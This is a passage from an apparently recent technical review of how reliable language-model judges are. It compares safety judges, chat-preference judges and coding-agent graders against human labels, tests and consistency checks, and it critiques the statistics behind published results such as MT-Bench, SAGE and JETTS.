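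They also report that 18% to 43% of all changed verdicts were "unreasonable", meaning that the case was clear and the rewrite kept the same meaning. This measure also counts changes caused by ordinary randomness. Half of the cases they drew for this analysis were clear and three of the five kinds of rewrite kept the meaning, so changes scattered at random would give about 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 31% even though rewording had no measurable effect on its verdicts.

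In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 judges changed their verdicts when the safety policy changed. Under one policy, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, any mention of a sensitive subject was unsafe, even in neutral information. On prompts in four languages, the judges should have changed over 15% of their verdicts but changed about 5% on average. Removing the original policy barely affected accuracy, which suggests that the judges were applying standards they learned in training.

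The judges could follow an unfamiliar rule when it didn't conflict with those standards. When told that only ball sports were unsafe, most judges were over 95% accurate on texts about sport and other harmless subjects. Alloula and colleagues also replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", which more than doubled the number of changed verdicts, but the extra changes weren't always improvements. These are the average balanced accuracies, in percent, on the multilingual data.

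| Policy | What the judge read | "Safe" and "unsafe" | "1" and "2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Request | 67.2 | 68.1 |
| Self-harm safe, sexual content unsafe | Request | 57.5 | 68.1 |
| Any sensitive subject unsafe | Request | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| Original | Request and answer | 72.6 | 70.8 |
| Self-harm safe, sexual content unsafe | Request and answer | 68.9 | 69.3 |
| Any sensitive subject unsafe | Request and answer | 68.4 | 49.4 |

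The neutral labels reversed the whole loss in the second row but sharply lowered the score in the last. Even under the original policy, scores were far below 90%, partly because the researchers wrote the safe requests to resemble unsafe ones.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Weng and colleagues measured whether verdicts moved in the right direction, not whether the new verdicts were correct. Half of the cases they drew had different human labels under a strict and a lenient standard. If the cases used for the switch kept that balance, about 50% of verdicts should have changed, which would mean DeepSeek-V3.2 changed too many and Haiku too few. Alloula and colleagues also asked judges to accept subjects they had learned to reject, which is probably harder than being more lenient overall.

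New facts were easier to convey to the judges than new policies. Alloula and colleagues collected 194 English prompts that used slang or referred to events from after July 2024. Explaining the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06, while irrelevant explanations had little effect. On the multilingual prompts, explaining regional terms did not consistently help, probably because most judges already knew them.

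### Borderline cases and human disagreement

People disagree about safety as well, so some of the judges' errors may be reasonable readings of a hard case. *BabelSafe* (2026) had ten people decide whether each item broke a written rule they were given. Individually, they matched the dataset's label 81.6% of the time overall, and 72.6% of the time on answers written to fall near the policy's boundary. A language model produced the labels, so in some of the mismatches the label may be wrong. A judge that scored 75% on the borderline answers would match the labels about as often as a person did.

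*Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 between human annotators on prompts chosen mostly because a strong safety classifier had got them wrong. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes three reasons for such disagreement: mistakes, such as labelling the request instead of the answer; gaps in the policy; and differences in values. A clearer policy can resolve only the disagreements caused by gaps in the policy.

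Judges tend to make errors on refusals where people disagree with each other. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a panel of judges matched the majority of three people on 45 of 50 answers. The panel agreed with the people on all 39 answers where they were unanimous, and they had split two to one on each of the five it got wrong.

Disagreement between annotators is a weaker explanation for judges' errors about harm. The annotators in the study by Zhou and colleagues gave the same harm label on 182 of 183 answers, and the judges still raised false alarms. Disagreement also doesn't explain why verdicts change when a policy is reworded. Weng and colleagues looked only at clear cases and found that, for their four smaller judges, rewording the policy without changing its meaning changed between 2.7% and 6.5% more verdicts than repeating the judgment did.

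## Open-ended chat judged against human votes

Suppose a user asks for a birthday message for a grandmother. One model writes two warm sentences and another writes eight lines of comic verse. Neither is wrong, and no answer key or policy favours either, so researchers who need a label ask people to vote. Each label records which message one person preferred on one occasion.

Two voters may pick different messages because their tastes differ, because one of them skimmed and missed a mistake, or because they liked both messages equally and had to choose. The votes look the same in all three cases. Better labelling can reduce disagreement caused by carelessness, but not disagreement caused by taste. Experts disagree too, as they did on the professional tasks in *GDPval*.

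### MT-Bench and its voters

The best-known votes come from MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues built in 2023. It has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories, and each question has a follow-up. In one, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. The categories include mathematics, coding and reasoning, so some of the votes were about correctness rather than taste.

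Six models answered the questions, from GPT-4 down to the much weaker LLaMA-13B. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. They were asked to use the tie button sparingly. They earned $20 for 20 questions, which Zheng and colleagues put at about $35 an hour, so they spent less than two minutes on each question on average.

Zheng and colleagues also sampled 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors ask two anonymous models their own question and vote on the answers. In the table, the MT-Bench rows cover first questions only. Chance agreement is 33% when ties are included and 50% when they are excluded.

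| Who is compared | Votes | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | MT-Bench | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a person | MT-Bench | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 and a person | Chatbot Arena | 64% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 and a person | Chatbot Arena | 54% | 83% |
| Claude and a person | Chatbot Arena | 53% | 84% |

The claim that GPT-4 agrees with people as often as they agree with each other comes from the first two rows. The results support it fairly well, though on the follow-up questions, with ties counted, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 67% of the time.

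The last column makes the three judges look more alike than they were, because it leaves out ties, and Zheng and colleagues counted contradictory verdicts as ties. Each judge was therefore scored only on the pairs where its verdicts were consistent, which were 63% of the Chatbot Arena pairs for GPT-4 but only 48% for Claude. With ties included, Claude was 11 points behind GPT-4 instead of three.

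### How high a judge could score

Zheng and colleagues estimated the highest score a judge could reach by comparing each person's votes with the majority, and got 90% without ties. But the majority included the person's own vote, and there were only about 1.6 votes per pair. When two people vote on a pair, each vote is half of the "majority", so the result is always halfway between their agreement rate and 100%. For the 81% agreement between people, that is 90.5%, so the published ceiling adds no information beyond the 81%.

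The 81% agreement between people limits how often a judge can match a human vote. If about 89% of people preferred the same answer in every pair, two people would agree 81% of the time, and a perfect judge would match a random voter 89% of the time. At the other extreme, if people were unanimous on 62% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, two people would again agree 81% of the time, but no judge could do better than 81%. GPT-4 scored 85%, so the ceiling is probably between 85% and 89%, give or take some sampling error, which leaves very little room for a better judge.

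Zheng and colleagues also collected some direct evidence on why people and GPT-4 disagreed. When a vote differed from GPT-4's verdict, they showed the voter GPT-4's explanation. Voters called it reasonable in 75% of cases, and in 34% they wanted to change their vote. In the other 41%, they accepted the explanation but kept their vote, which is consistent with a difference of taste. The 34% is harder to interpret, because some voters had probably missed something and others may have been swayed by a fluent argument. A control group that saw a fluent argument for the worse answer would have helped to distinguish these two causes.

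### Why very different judges get similar scores

In Norman and colleagues' study of 21 judges, kappa on MT-Bench ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51. GPT-4o agreed with the human voters 83% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 85% of the time. The gap between them was much larger on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively right and they scored 67% and 96%.

Disagreement among voters can't by itself explain why the gap between Opus and GPT-4o was only two points. Suppose Opus picked the more popular answer 96% of the time and GPT-4o only 67%, and that in every pair 89% of voters preferred the more popular answer. Opus would agree with a random voter 86% of the time (0.96 × 0.89 + 0.04 × 0.11) and GPT-4o 63% of the time, so the gap would shrink only from 29 points to 23. Even if voters were evenly split on 38% of the pairs and unanimous on the rest, it would still be 18 points. GPT-4o must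 therefore be far better at predicting votes than at finding right answers.

Ties don't explain the similar percentages either, because they exclude comparisons that people called ties. The percentages still include nearly tied pairs on which voters picked a winner.

The most likely explanation is the choice of pairs. In 2023, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% when two models were about equally good to nearly 100% when one was much better. MT-Bench has many lopsided pairs, such as GPT-4 against LLaMA-13B, which almost any judge gets right. On the closest pairs, voters are divided and no judge can do well, which leaves few pairs where a judge's skill makes a difference. JudgeBench has many more such pairs because Tan and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4o sometimes got wrong, and the right answer doesn't depend on a vote.

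Better data could test this:

- **Repeat votes.** If the same voter sees the same pair a month later and picks the other answer, the first vote was partly noise. If each voter sticks to a choice and they still disagree, the difference is one of taste.
- **Many votes per pair.** With 50 votes on each pair, researchers could see which pairs have a clear favourite and calculate the ceiling directly.
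- **Close pairs with a clear favourite.** If judges' scores spread out on answers of similar overall quality where most voters still agree, the old pairs were too easy. If the scores stay together, judges probably share a real limit.
- **A free choice to call a tie.** Voters could say whether they find two answers equally good or can't decide, and researchers could score those pairs separately.

### Looking for contradictions instead of votes

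*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SAGE, a test that uses no human labels and checks whether a judge contradicts itself. It has 650 questions with six answers each, which makes 15 pairs per question, and the judge sees every pair in both orders. In the easy version, six models of very different strength wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six.

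SAGE has two measures. Intra-pair instability is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places. Weak total order violation is the smallest number of verdicts, out of 30 per question, that would have to change to give a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. For example, if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking fits all three preferences, so at least one has to change.

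| Judge | Unstable pairs, easy | Unstable pairs, hard | Verdicts to change, easy | Verdicts to change, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.09 | 4.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5% | 39.6% | 1.76 | 6.36 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 2.16 | 6.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% | 50.2% | 2.50 | 7.87 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% | 4.43 | 7.69 |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% | 2.24 | 6.52 |

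Feng and colleagues report that inconsistency rises by roughly 200% on the hard version. The average share of unstable pairs across their 13 judges goes from about 15% to 41%, an increase of about 180%. The researchers write in the abstract that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are both inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but the results for GPT-5 Chat are much worse.

The second measure adds little to the first, because every unstable pair forces at least one change. With 15 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 25% instability rate on the hard version accounts for 3.75 of its 4.08 changes, and GPT-5 Chat's rate accounts for 6.54 of its 6.70. Apart from their sensitivity to order, these judges rarely show circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

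Zheng and colleagues had also found in 2023 that judges were less consistent when the answers were close in quality. In one of their tests, swapping the order of the answers changed about 1% of verdicts on GPT-3.5 against LLaMA-13B, compared with about a third of those on GPT-3.5 against Claude. The subject mattered too, with judges inconsistent on 14% of mathematics and coding questions and 58% of writing questions. When two pieces of writing are equally good, it may not matter much which one the judge picks. But if the judge supplies the reward in training, the model is then rewarded for little more than the order in which its answers appeared.

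Most of SAGE's questions aren't matters of taste, and RewardBench 2 supplies labels for 599 of the 650. Across the 13 judges, those that contradict themselves more also make more errors against those labels (correlation about 0.9). This is good evidence that contradictions predict errors on tasks with right answers, but weaker evidence about chat. A judge that always chose the longer answer would also get a perfect score on SAGE if no two answers were the same length.

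Writing one set of criteria for each question and using it for every pair cut unstable pairs by 16.1%. Feng and colleagues conclude that judges otherwise change their criteria from one pair to the next, which they call situational preference. These changes probably explain some of the inconsistency, but most of it remained when the criteria were fixed.

### What SAGE found in human raters

The last row of the table comes from 20 graduate students who judged a sample of 50 questions. Feng and colleagues take the 33.2% as a sign that human labels are fragile. But they gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so it shows how often two people disagreed, not whether one person would change their mind after a swap. A model judge's figure compares the judge with itself, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

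Unstable pairs also leave more changes unexplained in the human row than in the judges' rows. On the hard version, they account for only about 5 of the 6.52 changes. Differences of taste could produce the remaining changes even if every voter were consistent. Suppose Ann ranks three answers A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cara ranks them C, A, B. If Ann judges A against B, Ben judges B against C, and Cara judges C against A, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The combined votes form a cycle, although each person followed their own ranking.

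The SAGE raters took 7.3 minutes per comparison on the easy version and 10.4 on the hard one. The MT-Bench voters took less than two minutes per question, so carelessness may well account for more of the disagreement there. Even with much more time, two SAGE raters still disagreed on a third of the hard pairs.

### Scores that contradict comparisons

The order of answers can't sway a judge that scores each one separately, but its scores may conflict with its choices when it compares two answers directly. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B both score and compare answers to questions from MT-Bench and ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests. Its scores conflicted with its comparisons on 23.3% of pairs.

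The count of conflicts includes pairs where the judge gave both answers the same score and then picked a winner. With only five possible scores, this is bound to happen often, and it needn't mean that the judge's preference changed. Wang and colleagues replaced the single score with an average over a finer scale, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each score, which reduced conflicts to 14.9%.

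They also found that the judge's comparisons contradicted each other in 15.2% of small sets of answers. Most of these contradictions involved ties, such as calling A equal to B and B equal to C but preferring C to A. That isn't clearly irrational, since a reader may see no difference between the first and second drafts of a letter, or between the second and third, and still prefer the third to the first. Combining the judge's probabilities from both orders cut the rate to 4.4%, mostly because it left fewer ties.

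The rate of contradictions also depends heavily on whether it is counted per document or per set of three summaries. Gupta and Kumar, in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, studied judges of news summaries and found that 33% to 67% of documents had at least one circular preference among three summaries, while the overall violation rate was only 0.8% to 4.1%. The document figure is higher because each document has many sets of three, and one circular set is enough to count the document. Reliability depended more on the quality being assessed than on the judge, and relevance was the most reliably judged of the four qualities tested.

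### The choice of grading scale

Even the range of the scoring scale can change the result. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They could give fractional scores, so a shorter scale was not coarser. The items came in equal numbers from MT-Bench and five other collections.

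The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls as the differences between raters grow relative to the differences between items. Over all the items, agreement between the average person and the average judge was 0.85 on the 0–5 scale, 0.84 on 0–100 and 0.81 on 0–10. On MT-Bench alone, agreement was highest on the 0–10 scale, at 0.57, compared with 0.52 on 0–5 and 0.47 on 0–100. With only 25 items from MT-Bench, differences of that size could easily be due to chance, so the study gives little reason to prefer any particular scale for chat.

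Scores from different scales may not be comparable, because a judge can rate the same answer differently on each. When judges scored the same MT-Bench answers on three different scales, each judge's agreement with itself averaged 0.74. The average was 0.96 on MoralChoice, a set of moral questions. The weakest judge, Mistral 7B, had a self-agreement of only 0.48 on MT-Bench.

The correlation between people's and judges' scores was lower on MT-Bench than on any other collection, except on the 0–10 scale. But on the 0–5 scale, the average judge's scores were closer to people's on MT-Bench than on any other collection, with a typical gap of 8.5% of the scale. This could happen if the answers were of similar quality. When nearly every answer deserves about a 4, a judge that always gives a 4 is rarely far off, but its scores don't show which answers are better. The low correlation may come partly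 from how similar the answers were, much as kappa falls when nearly all answers are good.

The judges also agreed with one another less than people did on MT-Bench. Li and colleagues report a reliability of 0.90 for the human panel and 0.63 for the judges. Part of this gap comes from panel size, because averaging more scores raises reliability and there were 12 people but only six judges. Adjusted to six people, the human figure is about 0.82. The remaining gap is still large, and it counts against the idea that judging chat is only a matter of taste, since people with no shared standards could not produce such reliable averages.

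### Items with more than one defensible rating

A person rating a reply may think two different ratings are both fair. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that making raters choose only one can lead researchers to pick the wrong language-model judge.

A study that forces a choice between "yes" and "no" can mark a judge wrong when it disagrees with people only about which answer to choose when both are defensible. Suppose that, of 100 people asked whether a long reply to a short question is helpful, 45 think only "yes" is right, 25 think only "no" is right, and 30 could defend either. If those 30 all choose "no", it wins by 55 to 45. A judge that views the reply exactly as these people do, but chooses "yes" whenever both answers are defensible, will be marked wrong.

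The votes alone can't show how many raters found both answers reasonable, because the result could be 55–45 even if none did. Guerdan and colleagues therefore ask raters to tick every answer they consider reasonable. In the example, 75 people would tick "yes" and 55 would tick "no", and researchers could compare the judge with those shares. In tests on 11 rating tasks with nine models, judges chosen by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen this way.

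An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separates this effect from careless mistakes and from real differences of interpretation. In its simulations, careless mistakes usually harmed the choice of judge less, because they lower every judge's score similarly. The habit of leaning one way on an open question can reverse the ranking of judges, because it differs between people and judges.

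The simulations also suggest where to spend money on labels. Going from one rating per item to three helped more than changing the agreement measure. When raters could also say that both answers were reasonable, one rating per item did about as well as three without that option. These results come from simulated data, and real raters may use such an option inconsistently. A tie button serves a similar purpose in chat votes, but MT-Bench told its voters to avoid ties where they could.

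### Length and style

Judges' reputation for preferring long answers comes partly from another small test by Zheng and colleagues. They took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list, and inserted the reworded version before the original, which made the answer longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude each preferred the longer answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in two.

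Newer tests measure something else. Wen and colleagues tried five recent judges on LLMBar's trick pairs, and all five chose correctly more than 80% of the time. In *QEDBENCH*, the use of typeset formulas was only weakly associated with judges' scores.

| Test | What varied | What counts as bias |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated lists (2023) | Length, with no new content | Preferring the padded answer |
| LLMBar trick pairs, newer judges (2026) | Polish and whether the answer fits the request | Preferring the polished answer |
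| Formulas in proofs (2026) | Typesetting, as it happened to occur | Scores that rise with typesetting |

The results are consistent with newer judges being less swayed by padding and polish, but they can't show a trend because each result comes from a different protocol. The repeated-list test is also too easy for a modern judge, since the padded answer is clearly worse.

Bias in a judge is harder to identify in open-ended chat because voters also care about length and style. If most voters prefer longer answers, a judge that also prefers them is predicting the votes correctly. The MT-Bench instructions gave voters mixed guidance on length, telling them to consider the level of detail but not to let length influence them. To show that a judge is biased on chat, researchers would need to vary the length of answers while keeping the content fixed, and find that the judge's preferences change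 more than people's.

Measuring a judge's preference for its own style also requires comparing its verdicts with people's. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude gave itself one 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. But the judges also favoured some other models, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to say whether self-preference was the cause. A controlled test is difficult because it requires rewriting one model's answer in another's style without changing its quality.

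## Whether the scores hold for new models and real work

The benchmarks in the earlier sections use answers from models that existed when the researchers built the test. A developer usually needs a judge for the next model's answers, which may be wrong in different ways.

### A fixed judge and better agents

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested how a judge's errors change as the models it grades improve. In the study, 35 coding agents, which are language models set up to work on a software problem over many steps, each tried to fix the same 250 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's tests determined which patches counted as correct. The weakest agent solved 20% of the problems and the strongest 78%. The judges saw each problem and patch, but not the tests, and decided whether the patch solved the problem.

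| Judge | False acceptance, median agent | False acceptance, lowest to highest agent | False rejection, median agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% | 22.2% |

The same judge could reject nearly all of one agent's failed patches and accept nearly all of another's. On the same problems, judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. They also accepted more of the stronger agents' good patches, but the increase was larger for failed patches, so the judges were worse at telling the stronger agents' good patches from their failed ones.

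Faulty labels could produce the same pattern. SWE-bench's tests reject some correct patches, and these might make up a larger share of strong agents' failed patches. Li used GPT-5.5 to check a sample of patches against the developers' own fixes. Its verdict differed from the label on 23% of the failed patches that most judges had accepted, but no more often for strong agents than for weak ones. Faulty labels are therefore an unlikely explanation, though GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges, and no person had yet reviewed the patches.

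In a follow-up with eight agents built on different software, OpenHands, judges again accepted failures more readily from agents with higher success rates (rank correlation 0.94). The follow-up reused the 250 problems, so it doesn't show whether the pattern holds on new tasks. There is weaker evidence from web browsing, where experts had labelled the work of four agents. All 15 automatic graders accepted the strongest agent's failures more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, by 5 points on average.

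Fine-tuned judges have a similar problem. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) reports that most judges trained on answers from current models have difficulty evaluating answers from later models, but relatively little difficulty with answers from older ones.

### What this does to measured progress

Suppose an agent solves 60% of problems and its successor solves 65%. A judge that accepts 90% of good patches and 55% of bad ones gives pass rates of 76% and 77.75%, so the real gain of 5 points is measured as 1.75. If the judge instead accepts 65% of the successor's bad patches, the successor's pass rate is 81.25% and the measured gain is 5.25 points. This is close to the real gain only because the judge's leniency toward the successor offsets the understatement. With the same leniency, a successor that was no better than the original would still show a gain of 4 points.

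Li chose 20 upgrades in advance and compared three judges with the tests on each, for 60 comparisons. On average, the judges overstated the new version's gain by 2.8 points. Changes in their error rates added 6.8 points, and the usual shrinkage removed about 4. The typical error was 3.8 points in either direction, which is large given that half of the real differences were under 5 points. For one upgrade of an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tests showed a 0.4-point drop in the share of problems solved, while two of the judges reported gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points.

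In eight of the 60 comparisons, a judge reported a clear improvement where the tests were inconclusive, and in three it missed an improvement that the tests confirmed. No judge reported a clear decline where the tests showed a clear improvement. The judges ranked all 35 agents in roughly the right order. They are therefore much more useful for ranking a wide range of agents than for deciding whether a small upgrade is worth releasing.

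### Correcting with old error rates

The formula in the first section recovers the true pass rate if the error rates are known, but reusing rates measured on one version can give a wrong result for the next. In the example, applying the old rates to the successor's 81.25% would give (0.8125 − 0.55) ÷ (0.90 − 0.55) = 75%, which is 10 points too high. The uncorrected comparison was wrong by only a quarter of a point.

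The correction divides by the difference between the two acceptance rates, here 0.35, so it almost triples any error caused by a change in the rates. When Li corrected each new version's score with the previous version's rates, 59 of the 60 comparisons got worse, and the average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Sampling noise, which the division also enlarges, explains only part of this increase. In simulations where the error rates stayed constant, the correction raised the average error by a factor of only about 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data. The damage also depends on the judge. For Claude Opus 5.5, which stopped responding partway through the study, the error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points on the patches it judged.

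Collecting new labels for both versions avoids the problem, but then the judge adds little. When tests were run on 80 problems for each version, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the margin of error by only about 5%.

### A new habit that the label ignores

In one comparison, GPT-6 Sol, a strong judge, rated the weaker of two agents higher. The agents, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, handled customer requests for an online shop, and a conversation counted as successful if the shop's database ended in the correct state. GPT-4o's success rate was 9 points lower than Claude's, but the judge rated it 17.8 points higher.

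The shop's written policy barred agents from using a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, while GPT-4o broke it far less often. The database check didn't cover the rule, but the judge was instructed to enforce the policy. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in nearly a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's.

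Those rejections may be correct readings of the policy, so the judge was partly measuring something different from the label. A new model with different habits could cause the same mismatch, even if its work is no harder to judge.

### Eight conditions instead of one score

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits a judge's accuracy into eight conditions. Four are kinds of error in the worse answer: an invented fact, a reversed logical step, an overstated claim or a missing qualification. Three test whether the judge still picks the right answer when the writing is polished, the worse answer is padded or the answers swap order. The last is whether the judge's explanation supports its verdict.

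Researchers planted errors in answers to 2,092 questions on medicine, law, science, mathematics, logic and general knowledge. For 139 harder pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro added a small flaw to the right answer and some true details to the wrong one. The table gives accuracy in percent for two kinds of error.

| Judge | Invented fact, standard | Invented fact, harder | Missing qualification, standard | Missing qualification, harder |
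|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97 | 81 | 86 | 37 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94 | 77 | 93 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91 | 67 | 94 | 38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81 | 56 | 95 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 42 | 94 | 37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 67 | 27 | 95 | 52 |

Sonnet 4.5 was the best of these judges at spotting invented facts and the worst at noticing missing qualifications on the standard pairs. GPT-4o mini was the worst at the first task and the best at the second. A missing exception can matter a great deal in medical or legal answers, so a developer who picks a judge for them by its overall score could easily choose badly.

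The last column needs some caution because it covers only 30 pairs. The changes may also have made the labels less clear, since an answer that lacks a qualification but has extra true details could reasonably be judged better than one with a new flaw.

Padding the wrong answer to about twice its length had a large effect on some judges. On the standard pairs, GPT-4o picked the right answer both before and after padding only 62% of the time, compared with 90% before and after polishing. Sonnet 4.5 scored 93% with padding. Norman and colleagues measured almost no length bias in any of their 21 judges, including GPT-4o, so the result depends heavily on the test.

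Every judge was less accurate when Sonnet 4.5 replaced GPT-4o as the writer of the errors on 200 of the questions. Scores fell by 18 points on average and by up to 40 on invented facts, although an automatic check rated the new errors as no more subtle than the old ones. The ranking of the judges stayed much the same except on missing qualifications, so a judge's rank may hold for a new writer even when its score changes.

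The researchers also compared JudgeBench with JudgeBench-Pro, a set of similar answer pairs altered to exploit judges' biases. Averaged over knowledge, reasoning and consistency when the answers' order is swapped, scores fell by 47 points for Haiku 4.5, 39 for GPT-4o, 30 for Sonnet 4.5 and 11 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini lost 18 points on knowledge and none on reasoning. The sets differ in size (350 and 1,178 pairs), so some of the drop may come from different questions. Even so, Haiku's JudgeBench score would be a poor guide to how reliably it judges answers written to mislead it.

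### RAND's stress tests

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from the research organisation RAND that edits answers and checks whether a judge still gives the expected score. The paper tests four judges, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, on two sets of written answers about safety and one set of student essays. Judges made a yes-or-no decision on the safety answers and graded the essays from 1 to 6. The table shows how often the four judges gave the expected score, in percent.

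| What the judge saw | Dangerous misuse | Harmful content | Student essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated copies of the same answer | 83.3 | 68.2 | 37.5 |
| Changed spacing or indentation | 78.3 | 55.6 | 42.5 |
| A paraphrase | 57.5 | 71.7 | 60.0 |
| A longer version | 65.0 | 76.7 | 42.5 |
| A version with the opposite label | 50.0 | 63.3 | |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes impair judges more than paraphrasing does. The first row makes this doubtful, because the scores measure agreement with an expected label, and a judge that grades the original wrongly will usually fail on the edited version too. Compared with unedited copies, layout changes lowered scores by 5 points on misuse and 13 on harmful content, and raised them slightly on essays. Paraphrasing lowered scores by 26 points on misuse. Each set has only about ten items, so none of these differences is firm.

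The essay scores are also low partly because the scale has six grades, so a random grade would be exactly right only a sixth of the time. On essays written to match a particular grade, the judges were off by less than half a point on average.

A fourth test used records of agents at work. The researchers edited 16 transcripts to break the grading rules and 16 to satisfy them. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet in this test, caught 11 of the 16 violations, while each of the other judges caught 14. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly failed four of the good transcripts, and the other judges wrongly failed one each. These samples are too small to rank the judges. Opus and Gemini made six errors each, so they had the same overall accuracy, but Opus mostly missed violations and Gemini mostly failed good transcripts.

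### Hard items and familiar items

Researchers often keep only the pairs that confuse judges, which makes scores lower than they would be on everyday work. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, for example, accuracy was over 96% on all items but about 64% on the ambiguous ones.

The best estimate of a judge's accuracy comes from items sampled from the work it will do. Neither number is its accuracy for every use. An average user's questions may be mostly easy, but a developer comparing two strong models cares most about the cases where they differ, and those are often hard to judge.

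Contamination pushes scores the other way. A newer judge may have seen a public benchmark's questions, answers or even labels during training, and could then score well without being able to judge unfamiliar answers. JudgeBench and the first RewardBench have been public since 2024, so it is reasonable to worry that contamination inflated the high 2026 scores on both.

Direct evidence is scarce. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own. They suggest that some developers may have tuned their models to the first version. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower on the second version, but that alone doesn't show contamination, because the second version is harder by design. To reduce the risk of contamination, the researchers checked their new, mostly unpublished prompts for overlap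 with 20 common tests.

The study of judges' shelf life found that every trained judge was less accurate on questions that were not in its training data. The judges in Li's study may have been trained on SWE-bench's problems and the developers' fixes, yet two of them still accepted about two thirds of a typical agent's failed patches. If that familiarity helped them, they would do worse on private code.

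### Choosing between answers and accepting one

Many of the benchmark scores come from tests in which the judge chooses between answers, at least one of which is good. In practice, a judge often sees a single answer and has to accept or reject it. A judge that scores good answers 9 out of 10 and bad ones 8 will pick the better answer in every comparison between a good and a bad one, but with a pass mark of 7 it will accept both.

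Test pairs also guarantee that at least one option is worth choosing. If an agent solves 20% of its tasks and its attempts are independent, two attempts will both fail 64% of the time. If the prompt requires a winner, the judge will then pick a failed attempt, however good it is at comparisons.

*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges can pick the best of ten answers. When judges rated each answer from 1 to 5, they often gave the top score to many answers, and the most lenient judge gave it to all ten. Comparing answers in pairs usually worked better but needed far more verdicts.

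### Whether judges improve the final answer

The same study, which introduced a benchmark called JETTS, measured what users would gain from a judge. Eight models wrote answers to problems in mathematics, code and instruction following. One of the ten answers was the model's default, produced by always choosing the most likely next token, and the others involved some randomness. The researchers scored ten trained judges, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, like this:

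helpfulness = (result with judge − default result) ÷ (result with perfect judge − default result)

The best judge averaged 0.177. If the default answer is right 60% of the time and a perfect judge would reach 80%, a score of 0.177 means reaching about 63.5%. Choosing at random scored −0.193, because the default was usually better than the other answers. A judge can therefore do better than random choice and still give worse answers than keeping the default.

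The results varied by type of task:

- **Instruction following.** Judges helped most here, but only on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo decides which answer is better. They didn't help on IFEval, where a program checks the constraints. The gain may partly show that judges agree with another language model.
- **Mathematics.** Judges helped on two of the three sets. No judge reliably beat a majority vote, which just takes the most common final answer. Small judges usually made large models' results worse.
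- **Code.** Most judges made the results worse than the default, and using a larger judge relative to the model that wrote the code didn't help.

Benchmark scores only partly predicted these gains. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of one judge, Skywork-Critic, were only about 4 points apart on the first RewardBench, but their helpfulness was 0.039 and 0.177. One likely reason is that all ten answers here came from the same model, so judges could rely less on style than on RewardBench.

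The judges' written feedback was even less useful. When models used it to revise their answers, no judge's feedback led to better results than both the default answer and simple selection. The researchers read more than 100 revisions and found judges praising the presentation of wrong answers or complaining about the style of correct ones.

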